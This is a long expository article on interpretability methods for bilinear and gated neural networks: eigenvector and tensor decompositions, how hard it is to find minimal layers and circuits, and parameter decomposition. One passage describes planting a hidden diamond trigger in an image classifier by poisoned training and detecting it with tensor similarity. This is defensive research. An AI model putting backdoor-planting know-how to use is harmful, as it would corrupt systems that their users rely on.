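Complex multiplication is small enough to work out the cost by hand. The eigenvectors of the two interaction matrices give

ac − bd = ¼(a + c)² − ¼(a − c)² − ¼(b + d)² + ¼(b − d)²

ad + bc = ¼(a + d)² − ¼(a − d)² + ¼(b + c)² − ¼(b − c)²

Each output's interaction matrix has eigenvalues ½, ½, −½ and −½, so the two outputs have eight terms in total, although three shared products are enough. The repeated eigenvalues allow some choice of eigenvectors, but no choice gives the two outputs a common eigenvector. Dropping small terms doesn't help either, because all eight are the same size, and removing any one removes a quarter of the squared size of its interaction matrix.

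Pairing each positive square with a negative one recovers the four schoolbook products ac, bd, ad and bc. Reducing these to three requires Gauss's trick, which uses both ac and bd in each output. A method that analyzes each output separately cannot find it.

### Choosing the output directions

When nobody knows which output directions are meaningful, Pearce and colleagues use a simplified HOSVD that computes only the output singular value decomposition instead of all three. Each singular value comes with an output direction and an interaction matrix, and they then split the matrix into eigenvectors.

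No k output directions, each paired with an arbitrary interaction matrix, give a smaller squared error than the top k singular directions. But the interaction matrices can have any rank, so a few output directions may still need many terms. For complex multiplication, both singular values are one, so every perpendicular pair of output directions is equally good. Each direction again has four eigenvectors, so the total is still eight.

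In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the most important direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, especially 5. The second most important direction separated digits by the slant of their top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions much more interpretable than the ten digits, but they expect the method to be more useful for networks with many outputs.

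A third option is to start from features that another method, such as a sparse autoencoder, has found. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to express a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. With one dictionary for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs, a change of basis rewrites the interaction tensor in terms of features. Each entry then indicates how strongly two input features together drive an output feature.

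This rewriting does not shorten the explanation of the layer as a whole, though it gives a short one for any single input. In a small language model that Pearce and colleagues studied, the layer has 512 inputs and the dictionary has 2,048 features, which gives 2,098,176 pairs for each output feature. The dictionary uses only 30 features at a time, so at most 465 of these pairs matter for any one input. The explanation also depends on the data used to train the dictionary, while the eigenvectors of a layer come from its weights alone.

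### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues trained small networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They took one output direction per class and drew the eigenvectors as images. In one model, each digit has 512 eigenvalues, only a small fraction of which are far from zero.

For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two respond to the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors are mostly edge detectors, such as one for the gap between trouser legs.

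Few eigenvectors are needed to classify digits well. In the workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues, keeping ten per digit lowered accuracy by less than one percent. The truncated layer uses 100 squares in place of 300 hidden units, but it is not a shorter exact decomposition of the original layer. To classify correctly, it only has to give the right answer the highest score, as with modular addition.

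The eigenvectors are also fairly reproducible. Over five training runs for each model size, the top eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, generally higher for larger models. (A cosine similarity of one means that two directions are the same, and zero means that they are perpendicular.) In the workshop paper, the top eigenvectors of a model with only 30 dimensions had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 with those of a model with 300. Two random directions in a 784-pixel image typically have a similarity of about 0.04, although smooth images overlap more than random ones. The eigenvectors are stable partly because they depend only on the function a layer computes, so reordering or rescaling its hidden units does not change them.

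Low rank is partly a result of training. Pearce and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes the small eigenvalues towards zero. Adding random noise to the training images made the eigenvectors look more like digits. Without noise, some eigenvectors concentrated on rarely active pixels at the edge of the image, which is a sign of overfitting. The researchers used these patterns to construct a mask without running the network or optimising the mask. Adding it to images caused misclassifications, which shows that the eigenvectors describe something the network uses.

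The clearest success was on a puzzle with a known answer. Stephen Casper had published a network that sorts MNIST images by a hidden rule and challenged others to find the rule. The label is "true" if an image resembles either a particular picture of a 1 or its negative. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained their own bilinear network on the task. The difference between its two outputs had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was the hidden picture.

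This rule suits the method unusually well. A squared term is large when the input matches a pattern or its negative, so one term and a threshold can express the whole rule. The network needed bias terms to learn the threshold. It also had two smaller eigenvectors that seemed to overfit the training images and disappeared with stronger regularisation. The method could not have solved the original puzzle directly, because Casper's network was not bilinear.

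### A negation circuit in a language model

Pearce and colleagues also looked for interactions in a six-layer language model with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, is a pair of output features in the fourth layer that are both active on words such as "not" and "never". One makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to follow, and the other does the same for negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". The two features point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

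The first feature, which favours positive words, works roughly like a logical "and". Its strongest interactions are between input features for negation and those for negative sentiment. Either kind alone has almost no effect, but together they raise the probability of a positive word.

The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. Let p and q be the components of the input along their eigenvectors. Their combined contribution is

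0.62p² − 0.66q² ≈ (0.79p + 0.81q)(0.79p − 0.81q),

which is a single product. The eigendecomposition thus takes two terms to describe what one untied hidden unit could do. A sentiment feature without a negation contributes about equally to p² and q², so the two terms nearly cancel. Adding a negation makes the positive term much larger.

These two eigenvectors only partly reproduce the feature's activity, with a correlation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 at large values. To see whether other features are similar, the researchers approximated output features in three language models, the largest with 335 million parameters. On inputs where the feature was active, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave more than 0.75 for most features. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for a little over half of the variance, so two terms roughly approximate a typical feature.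 The approximation is usually worse on inputs where the feature is inactive.

The apparent rank depends on the dictionary as well as the layer. Training a sparse autoencoder 16 times longer, with the layer's weights unchanged, raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the autoencoder's reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. A poor choice of output directions can therefore make a layer look much more complicated than a better choice would.

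### Stacked layers multiply the terms

In a network with several layers, one can repeat the eigendecomposition layer by layer, starting from the last. Each eigenvector of the last layer is a direction in the output of the layer before, so it has its own interaction matrix and eigenvectors in that layer. In the network with 300 dimensions, one digit has up to 300 eigenvectors in the second layer and 90,000 in the first, and a third layer would bring this to 27 million. The workshop paper describes the method as useful for small models but unlikely to scale to large ones.

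The top of this tree was still simple in a two-layer digit classifier, where each digit typically had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For a 6, the positive branch contained sharp strokes specific to that digit, while part of the negative branch contained vague 6-like shapes. The researchers suspect that the vague shapes help to reject other digits that look a little like a 6. An image of such a digit would activate the vague shapes, which count against a 6, without strongly activating the sharp strokes.

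*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) avoids the growth by never writing out the tree. It treats a stack of bilinear layers, called a χ-net, as a tensor network, which is a large tensor stored as smaller tensors with some of their indices joined. A stack of L layers computes polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ, but storing it takes only one three-way tensor per layer, plus the input and output matrices.

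Their algorithm reduces the number of directions that pass between layers:

1. From the input upwards, rewrite each layer so that its output directions are perpendicular and have length one, and move the correction into the next layer. The network still computes the same function.
2. From the output downwards, compute for each connection a matrix that measures how much every direction contributes to the tensor of the whole network. Its eigenvectors put the directions in order of importance.
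3. Remove the least important directions.

For a network with L layers and h directions per layer, the algorithm's running time grows as L × h⁴. The algorithm also has a bound on the error from removing directions. In a three-layer network, removing directions affects 15 places in the unfolded tree, so discarding at most a fifteenth of one percent of the squared size at each place keeps the relative error of the whole tensor below ten percent. This bound applies to the weights, and Dooms and colleagues left a bound on the network's loss to future work.

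They tested the algorithm on a three-layer network with 256 dimensions, trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits from street photographs. They could remove about 70 percent of the directions without lowering the accuracy of 85 percent, and about 90 percent with only a small drop. They also calculated an effective number of directions, which gives little weight to small singular values, and compared it with the result of decomposing each layer in isolation:

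| Connection, from input to output | Each layer in isolation | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 229.2 | 5.7 |

The numbers in the last column are much smaller because a layer can have many strong directions that later layers hardly use. But the values close to two come largely from the constant 1 that the network adds to its input. Interactions with this constant make up about 90 percent of the size of the first two layers, so these layers are nearly linear. Without the constant, the effective number is about 14 at every connection.

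This is a count of directions rather than terms, as in a Tucker decomposition. Fourteen directions still allow 105 different pairs for each output, and the last layer used many of them. Memory also limits the algorithm, because it needs each layer's full three-way tensor, which has about 17 million entries with 256 dimensions and about 69 billion with 4,096.

### Learning quadratic features from activations

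Products can also describe the activity of a network whose layers are not bilinear. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained autoencoders on the language model Qwen3-0.6B. Each feature is a product fⱼ = (lⱼ·x)(rⱼ·x), where x is the model's internal activity at one layer. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct x ⊗ x, the table of all pairwise products of x's entries, as a sum of the rank-one matrices lⱼ ⊗ rⱼ weighted by fⱼ.

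Since x has 1,024 entries, the table has about a million, but training never has to build it. The inner product of two rank-one matrices, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, is

(l ⊗ r)·(l′ ⊗ r′) = (l·l′)(r·r′).

The squared error is therefore

Σⱼ Σₖ fⱼfₖ(lⱼ·lₖ)(rⱼ·rₖ) − 2 Σⱼ fⱼ² + (x·x)²,

which involves only vectors of length 1,024. An autoencoder with 16,384 features took about ten minutes to train on one consumer graphics card.

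Up to a point, a penalty made the features much more selective without worsening reconstruction. Two autoencoders that started from different random weights learned overall maps from x ⊗ x to its reconstruction that were more than 99 percent similar. Dooms and Gauderis then combined features that tend to work together and plotted the model's activity in the three most important dimensions of each combination. Roughly half of the about 50 combinations had some nonlinear structure. For example, the first digits of years formed a circle.

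Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, compared three kinds of feature on Qwen 3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters. The simplest features have one product each. Composite features mix an average of about 16 products from a shared list of 16,384, and unrestricted features can mix all of them. In every layer tested, the unrestricted features had the smallest reconstruction error and the single products had the largest. Five dimensions captured most composite features well, but the unrestricted features consistently had high rank, so low rank appeared only when the researchers imposed it.

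Autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty again had similar overall maps, which agreed by more than 90 percent when the penalties were similar. But they agreed on only 15 to 50 percent of their individual features under the best one-to-one matching. This is compatible with the uniqueness theorems for tensors. Two autoencoders with single-product features would generally have the same features if their maps were identical, but their features can be very different if the maps agree by only 90 percent.

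Bilinear autoencoders don't compute the minimal rank either. Researchers set the number of features beforehand, at several times the dimension of x. The autoencoders instead keep the number of features that are strongly active at once small, and sometimes also the number of products in each feature.

### Checking a proposed decomposition

The identity for rank-one matrices extends to terms with three vectors, which makes it easy to check whether a short layer matches a long one. Let one layer have hidden units with input vectors l and r and output weights d, and let the other have l′, r′ and d′. The inner product of their symmetrised interaction tensors is the sum, over all pairs of hidden units, of

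½(d·d′)[(l·l′)(r·r′) + (l·r′)(r·l′)].

The squared difference between the layers A and B is then A·A − 2A·B + B·B.

For example, let A be the layer that multiplies complex numbers with four products and B the one that uses Gauss's three. In A·B, only four pairs of units contribute: ac with ac, bd with bd, ad with (a + b)(c + d), and bc with (a + b)(c + d). Each contributes ½, for a total of 2. A·A and B·B are also 2, so the squared difference, A·A − 2A·B + B·B, is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, and the layers compute the same function.

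The check is fast even for large layers. For two layers with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and 11,008 hidden units, each inner product takes about 2.5 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. The same formula gives the shorter layer's exact distance from the original whether a person, a search program or a language model proposed it. Gradient descent could also minimise this distance without any data, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best short layer. Rounding limits the precision, because the calculation subtracts nearly equal numbers.

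Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues divide the inner product A·B by the sizes of A and B to get a score called tensor similarity. It ranges from −1 to 1, and for single layers it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. They mostly use a variant that equals the average agreement of the outputs over all Gaussian inputs. For two interaction matrices Q and Q′, this average is 2 tr(QQ′) + tr(Q) tr(Q′), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, so it can also be computed without sampling.

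Deeper networks are compared layer by layer. The first layer gives a table G of inner products between the outputs of one network and those of the other. In the next layer, lᵀGl′ replaces l·l′, and likewise for the other vectors, which gives a new table. After the last layer, the diagonal entries of the table sum to the inner product of the two full tensors. This avoids building the full tensors. For three layers with 256 dimensions, each slice of a full tensor would have 256⁸ entries, or about 2 × 10¹⁹.

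A low score can be misleading for deep networks because the recursion symmetrises each layer separately. For example, one two-layer network might compute (x₁x₂)(x₃x₄) and another (x₁x₃)(x₂x₄). These are the same function, but their symmetrised inner product is zero because the first layers have no products in common. A score of 1 still proves that the functions match up to a positive factor. Apart from rounding, running both networks on one random input is enough to test for exact equality at any depth, because two different polynomials almost never agree at a random point. Unlike the score, this test does not measure how close two different networks are.

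Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used the score to detect a hidden trigger. They trained a one-layer classifier on SVHN, then continued training after adding a small black diamond to the corner of ten percent of the images and labelling those images 9. The resulting network classified 96 percent of images with the diamond as 9, and still classified 81 percent of clean test images correctly. The table gives the average similarity between checkpoints from the same phase of training, minus the average similarity between checkpoints from different phases, so a larger number is a clearer sign that the network changed between phases.

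| What the researchers compared | Difference |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Interaction tensors | 0.24 |
| Interaction tensors, output for 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

The last comparison is the clearest, but it requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity shows that the network changed and that the change mainly affects the digit 9, but not what the trigger looks like. It also requires a checkpoint from before the attack.

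They also followed the modular addition network through its training. This network shows grokking, meaning that it fits the training examples almost at once but learns to answer new ones only much later. The similarities between checkpoints formed three blocks, for the initial weights, the memorised answers and the final solution. The network kept changing after it reached perfect accuracy on new examples, and its frequencies settled only near the end of training.

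A comparison over all Gaussian inputs can count differences that never matter in practice. In a test with nine input distributions, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of them, but only at 0.61 for the ninth. In that one, one of the four inputs was always −10, so a large share of the weights did not affect the answer. A short decomposition could likewise fail the exact check and still describe well what a layer does on real data.

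### How well bilinear networks perform

Apart from bilinear autoencoders, these methods only work on networks with bilinear layers, and most current language models use other kinds. Pearce and colleagues compared six-layer language models of about 30 million parameters that differed only in the type of layer. With the same amount of data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337 (lower is better), against 1.332 for ReGLU and 1.321 for SwiGLU, two layers that apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors. The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's loss with six percent less data. With the same training time, the losses were practically equal, at 1.337 for the bilinear and ReGLU models and 1.336 for the SwiGLU model.

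Dooms and colleagues found a slightly larger gap for images. On SVHN, their χ-nets with one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth. With four layers, the χ-net reached 86.5 percent and the ReLU network reached 88.0 percent.

Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing language model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, to use bilinear layers. They gradually removed the nonlinear function from its SwiGLU layers over 120 million tokens of training, then trained it on another 280 million. Its loss ended up about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept its original layers and received the same extra training, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion took little data compared with the three trillion tokens used to train TinyLlama originally.

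Making a whole transformer multilinear also requires replacing its attention mechanism, which moves information between words. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replaced it with the product of two linear attention patterns and trained a two-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They cite other work in which such models performed nearly as well as standard transformers, but name performance as the main risk for their approach. If multilinear models fall behind at larger scales, developers will have little reason to use them, and the methods will mostly be useful for studying small test models.

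## Do explanations of ordinary networks face the same barrier?

Most deployed language models use layers that no single interaction tensor describes. Finding the narrowest gated layer is still NP-hard in the worst case, because gated layers can imitate bilinear ones. For almost all weights, though, the exact problem is easy because the layer is already as narrow as possible. Researchers who study ordinary networks mostly look for other kinds of short explanation, such as small circuits. Some of these are also hard to find, but for reasons that have little to do with tensor rank.

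### Gated layers as collections of tensors

A hidden unit in a gated layer adds

w g(u·x)(v·x)

to the output. Here w is the unit's output direction, u and v are its two input vectors, and g is a fixed function called the gate. With g(z) = z, this is a bilinear unit. ReGLU uses ReLU as its gate. SwiGLU uses SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smooth curve that is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for very positive z.

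A ReGLU unit is zero on one side of the boundary u·x = 0 and equals the bilinear unit w(u·x)(v·x) on the other. In any region of inputs that no boundary crosses, the same gates are open, so the layer is exactly a bilinear layer made up of the open units. Each region therefore has its own interaction tensor, with at most one term per open unit. A region-by-region explanation would be very long, because a layer with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 units in general position has more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ regions.

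SwiGLU has no such regions, but near zero it has a power series:

SiLU(z) = z/2 + z²/4 − z⁴/48 + …

One unit therefore contributes ½(u·x)(v·x) in degree two, ¼(u·x)²(v·x) in degree three, and −(1/48)(u·x)⁴(v·x) in degree five. Summing over the units gives one tensor for each degree, with three indices for degree two, four for degree three, and so on. Each hidden unit supplies one term to each tensor. Arefin and colleagues conclude that, for each tensor, the layer's width is at least the smallest number of such terms that add up to it. The series converges only for |z| below π, but the bound depends only on the layer's behaviour near zero.

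### Why the tensors only give lower bounds

Every region or degree might need only one term even though the layer needs two units. For ReGLU, take

x₁x₂ = ReLU(x₁)x₂ − ReLU(−x₁)x₂.

On each side of x₁ = 0, only one of the two units is active, so each region's tensor has one term. But a single ReGLU unit is zero for half of all inputs, so it can't compute x₁x₂ everywhere.

For SwiGLU, Arefin and colleagues give the example (SiLU(x₁) + SiLU(2x₁))x₂. Its terms of each degree form a multiple of a single product, such as x₁x₂ or x₁²x₂. A one-unit replacement would have to be A SiLU(sx₁)x₂ for some A and s. Matching degree two requires As = 3, and matching degree three requires As² = 5, so s = 5/3 and A = 9/5. Degree five then requires As⁴ = 17, but these values give about 13.9. The gate fixes the proportions between the degrees, so one cannot choose the best decomposition for each degree separately.

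### How hard it is to find the narrowest gated layer

Both gates satisfy g(z) − g(−z) = z. Two gated units with opposite gate vectors, u and −u, can therefore reproduce one bilinear unit, and 2m gated units can reproduce a bilinear layer of width m.

Fewer gated units than this never suffice if m is the smallest possible bilinear width. Suppose a ReGLU layer computes a quadratic function.

1. Each unit changes its formula at its boundary u·x = 0, but the quadratic function has the same formula everywhere. The changes at each boundary must therefore cancel.
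2. Collect all the units with the same boundary, and rescale them so that their gate vectors are u or −u. Let N be the sum of the matrices w ⊗ v over the units with gate vector u. For the changes to cancel, the units with gate vector −u must add up to −N.
3. Together these units compute (u·x)Nx, which takes rank(N) bilinear units. The gated version needs at least rank(N) units with gate vector u and as many with −u.

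The smallest ReGLU width for a quadratic function is thus twice the smallest number of untied bilinear units. The earlier argument showed that finding this number of units is NP-hard, so finding the narrowest ReGLU layer is NP-hard as well. The same holds for SwiGLU, by a similar argument with complex inputs in which the points z = ±iπ, where SiLU is infinite, take the place of the boundaries. No published theorem seems to state either result.

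The same reasoning shows that most gated layers are easy. If no two gate vectors of a ReGLU layer are parallel, and no unit is zero, each unit has its own boundary. Every layer that computes the same function needs at least one unit for each boundary, so the original layer has the smallest possible width. For SwiGLU, it is enough that no two gate vectors are equal or opposite. Checking this for 11,008 units means comparing about 61 million pairs of vectors, which takes a computer seconds. Proving that a particular bilinear layer of this size has the smallest possible width is much harder.

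For a trained SwiGLU layer, we can therefore expect to prove quickly that no shorter list of gated units reproduces the layer exactly. Any shorter explanation has to be approximate or take a different form.

Approximation brings back the problem of border rank. No finite SwiGLU layer computes x₁²x₂ exactly, but two units come as close as we like:

(2/ε²)(SiLU(εx₁) + SiLU(−εx₁))x₂ = x₁²x₂ − (ε²/12)x₁⁴x₂ + …

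For ε = 0.1 the output weights are already 200, and they grow without bound as ε shrinks.

Arefin and colleagues trained small gated networks to compute x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ from four Gaussian inputs. On x₁x₂, ReGLU and SwiGLU reached nearly machine precision with two units, while a bilinear layer needs only one. No network reached that precision on x₁²x₂, though SwiGLU had the lowest error. ReGLU can't match this target because doubling the input multiplies ReGLU's output by four and the target by eight. As in the earlier experiments, a large error didn't always mean that the layer was too narrow. With four units on x₁x₂, a SwiGLU variant with u = v stalled at an error near 10⁻³ in one experiment and reached 5.5 × 10⁻¹³ in another.

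### From tensor rank to network width

For layers whose units raise a linear function to a power p, tensor rank and width are almost the same quantity. Boix-Adsera proves that if a tensor with p + 1 indices has rank r, such a layer can compute the corresponding polynomials with at most Cr units, where C depends only on p. A rank-one term is a product of p linear functions with output weights, and a few powers add up to any such product. For p = 3, four cubes are enough:

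24abc = (a + b + c)³ − (a + b − c)³ − (a − b + c)³ + (a − b − c)³.

Each unit is a rank-one term, so a layer of width m has a symmetrised tensor of rank at most m. If this rank is R, the narrowest layer therefore has at least R units, and by the lemma it has at most CR. A fast algorithm for finding a layer at most twice as wide as the narrowest would therefore give a fast estimate of R to within a factor of 2C.

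This does not show that the narrowest layer is hard to find. Swernofsky's theorem rules out only approximations to tensor rank within about 0.05 percent, and the lemma loses a factor of two even for squares, so a method could find a layer close to the narrowest without contradicting any known theorem about tensor rank. Shitov's proof, which keeps track of single terms, does show that the exact problem is NP-hard for squares.

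Boix-Adsera uses the lemma to explain how a few small groups of units could replace a dense layer on real activations. If every input combines at most k features from a dictionary of nearly perpendicular vectors, and each feature's interactions with the rest of the input have rank at most r, then each feature can have its own group of at most Cr units, and only k groups need to run for each input.

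### Circuits: choosing among existing parts

A circuit is the part of a network responsible for some behaviour, such as adding two numbers. Someone looking for a small circuit chooses among the network's existing neurons or connections. A network with n neurons has a finite number of possible circuits, 2ⁿ, whereas the vectors in a tensor decomposition can point in any direction.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a small circuit is often NP-hard too. They study fully connected ReLU networks with yes-or-no outputs. A circuit is sufficient for an input if it still gives the network's answer when all other neurons are deleted. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit with at most s neurons exists is NP-complete even for a single input.

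Their proof starts from the problem of finding a group of mutual friends. To find three, we can build a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair of friends, and one output neuron. The input switches on every person's neuron. A pair's neuron switches on only if the neurons for both people are on, and the output switches on if at least three pair neurons are on. We then look for a circuit of eight neurons that keeps the output on. It needs the input, the output and three pair neurons, which leaves room for only three people. Since three people can form only three pairs, all of them must be friends. To find 300 mutual friends, as in the Facebook example, we would look for a circuit of 45,152 neurons.

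The difficulty here comes from choosing a subset, not from tensor rank, even though friendships also appeared in the proof that the best rank-one term is hard to find. The network has only four layers of neurons, and all its weights are 0 or 1, so restricting the problem to shallow networks or simple weights doesn't remove the difficulty.

Other questions about circuits vary in difficulty:

| What one looks for | For one input or a given set | For all inputs |
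|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit with at most s neurons | NP-complete | complete for a class above NP |
| At most s neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most s neurons that carry a behaviour over when copied from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| At most s neurons that include part of every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The number of sufficient circuits of bounded size | #P-complete | #P-hard |
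| A sufficient circuit of any size with one neuron known to be essential | polynomial time | open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | polynomial time | open |

(#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions an NP problem has.)

Looking only for very small circuits doesn't make the first four problems easy either. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 4 × 10⁶¹ subsets of 20 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues show that a standard conjecture in complexity theory, FPT ≠ W[1], rules out any method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, even if it grows exponentially or faster with the size of the circuit. This conjecture is stronger than P ≠ NP. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which would have implied the conjecture. That removed one argument in its favour, but the conjecture is still open.

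They also rule out several kinds of approximation for these four problems, under standard assumptions. No fast method always stays within a fixed number of neurons of the optimum, and none can get as close to the optimum, in percentage terms, as one chooses. Allowing a method to use randomness or to fail on a few inputs doesn't help. The percentage result doesn't rule out a fast method that stays within some fixed factor of the optimum, such as one that always finds a circuit at most twice as large as necessary.

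Binary search solves the easy case, which is to find a circuit with one essential neuron. Deleting the neurons one by one, in any order, must break the circuit at some step, because the full network gives the right answer and the empty one doesn't. Repeatedly halving the range of steps finds such a step with about 14 tests for 11,008 neurons. The working circuit just before that step is called quasi-minimal. It may contain thousands of useless neurons besides the essential one.

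Popular circuit discovery programs delete one component at a time and keep the deletion if the network's behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that these programs are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why their results are often useful but contain superfluous parts. They also doubt that trained networks are easier than the worst case, because circuits from existing methods often fail on new inputs. That seems like weak evidence, since a circuit can also fail for other reasons, such as a bad test set. Nobody has shown that trained networks contain anything like the friendship puzzle.

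Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the search by scoring each connection by how much performance changes when only that connection is removed. This takes one measurement per connection instead of one per subset, and the model Gemma 2 2B had about 79,000 connections. Sun then compared the scores across 64 kinds of addition problem. The model relied on noticeably different connections when the first number was longer than when the second was, and swapping the lengths could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. The scores are easy to compute, but they don't identify a smallest circuit. If two connections do the same job, removing either one alone has no effect, so both score zero.

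### Circuits with provable guarantees

Circuit methods usually test a proposed circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that the circuit's output stays close to the network's on every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of a given image. They connect the circuit and the full network to the same input and use a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. A similar construction covers every value the deleted components could take when the full network runs on inputs from a chosen region.

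They distinguish four meanings of "minimal". Their example is a network that adds the outputs of six components modulo 2 (written ⊕). The outputs are x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, so the network's output is x₂.

| Kind of circuit | Guarantee | Example | Tests for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing one known component breaks it | the first five | about log n |
| Locally minimal | removing any one component breaks it | x₂, x₁, x₁ | at most about n² |
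| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂ | n, under the condition below |
| Smallest | no working circuit has fewer components | x₂ | no efficient method in general |

The locally minimal circuit shows why deleting components one at a time can stop too early. Removing either x₁ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves x₂, which is the right answer.

This cannot happen if adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Hadad and colleagues show that a sufficiently strict test has this property. The circuit must work across the whole input region and for all replacement values in a region at least as large, and any mixture of allowed replacement values must also be allowed. One pass of greedy deletion then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. The stricter test therefore makes it easier to guarantee that no part is superfluous, but each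 test takes much longer.

Even under this condition, finding the smallest circuit remains a hard combinatorial problem. Hadad and colleagues approach it by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the network. Every working circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so for all of them is the smallest circuit. Finding this collection is the hitting set problem, which is NP-complete, but existing solvers often handle it well. If only some of the blocking sets are known, the size of the smallest collection that hits them is a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. If that collection also passes the test, it is provably a smallest circuit. In their experiments, blocking sets of at most three components were sometimes enough to prove this.

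They tested the guarantees on small image networks, with neurons as components for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other datasets. This table compares greedy deletion using sampled tests with greedy deletion using proofs over a region around the inputs:

| Dataset | Components, sampled | Components, proved | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Average time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
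| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the circuits found with proofs hold throughout the region by construction. They are only slightly larger than the sampled circuits, so many of the sampled ones were small partly because they left out something necessary. But the sampled method took less than a second, and current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

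A different guarantee covers changes to the examples that define a behaviour. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a circuit discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that nearly every run includes. If each run drops an example with probability 0.9 and the required agreement is 95 percent, their theorem guarantees with high confidence that no five insertions, deletions or replacements in the original set would change the decision about any certified component. On image models and GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits had up to 80 percent fewer components than the uncertified ones and were often more accurate. They are smaller because the method leaves out unstable components, but the theorem does not rule out a still smaller circuit.

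### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition does invent new parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They write the list θ of all the weights in a network as a sum of components, θ = P₁ + P₂ + …, and each component can include weights from several layers. Training minimises three things together:

- the difference between θ and the sum of the components,
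- the change in the output when the network runs with only the few components that matter most for the current input, and
- the complexity of those few components, measured by the ranks of their weight matrices.

Rank changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The researchers penalise the sum of σᵖ over each matrix's singular values σ, for some p between 0 and 1. With p = ½, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-one matrix with the same Frobenius norm, whose single nonzero singular value is √2, has a penalty of about 1.19. The penalty also falls when all the singular values shrink, so the fitted components tend to be too small.

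A toy model shows how this differs from looking for the fewest terms. The network compresses five inputs, of which usually only one is nonzero, into two dimensions and is trained to restore them. Its 2 × 5 weight matrix W has rank two, so it is the sum of two rank-one matrices, but both would be active on almost every input. Splitting W into its five columns takes five rank-one matrices, but only one of them matters when a single input is active. Attribution-based parameter decomposition recovered the five columns. It also separated 100 simple functions in a network with 50 hidden units, and functions spread over two layers.

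Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) removed the rank penalty in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* by making every piece a rank-one matrix. A learned function gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. During training, each piece is multiplied by a random number between its importance and 1, and the output should stay the same. A penalty keeps the importances low. A piece with importance zero must therefore be removable in whole or in part, whatever happens to the other unimportant pieces. This method avoided the shrinkage and was less sensitive to its settings. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* later used the method to recover a known two-step circuit in a toy transformer and to find pieces of GPT-2 Small related to golf and basketball.

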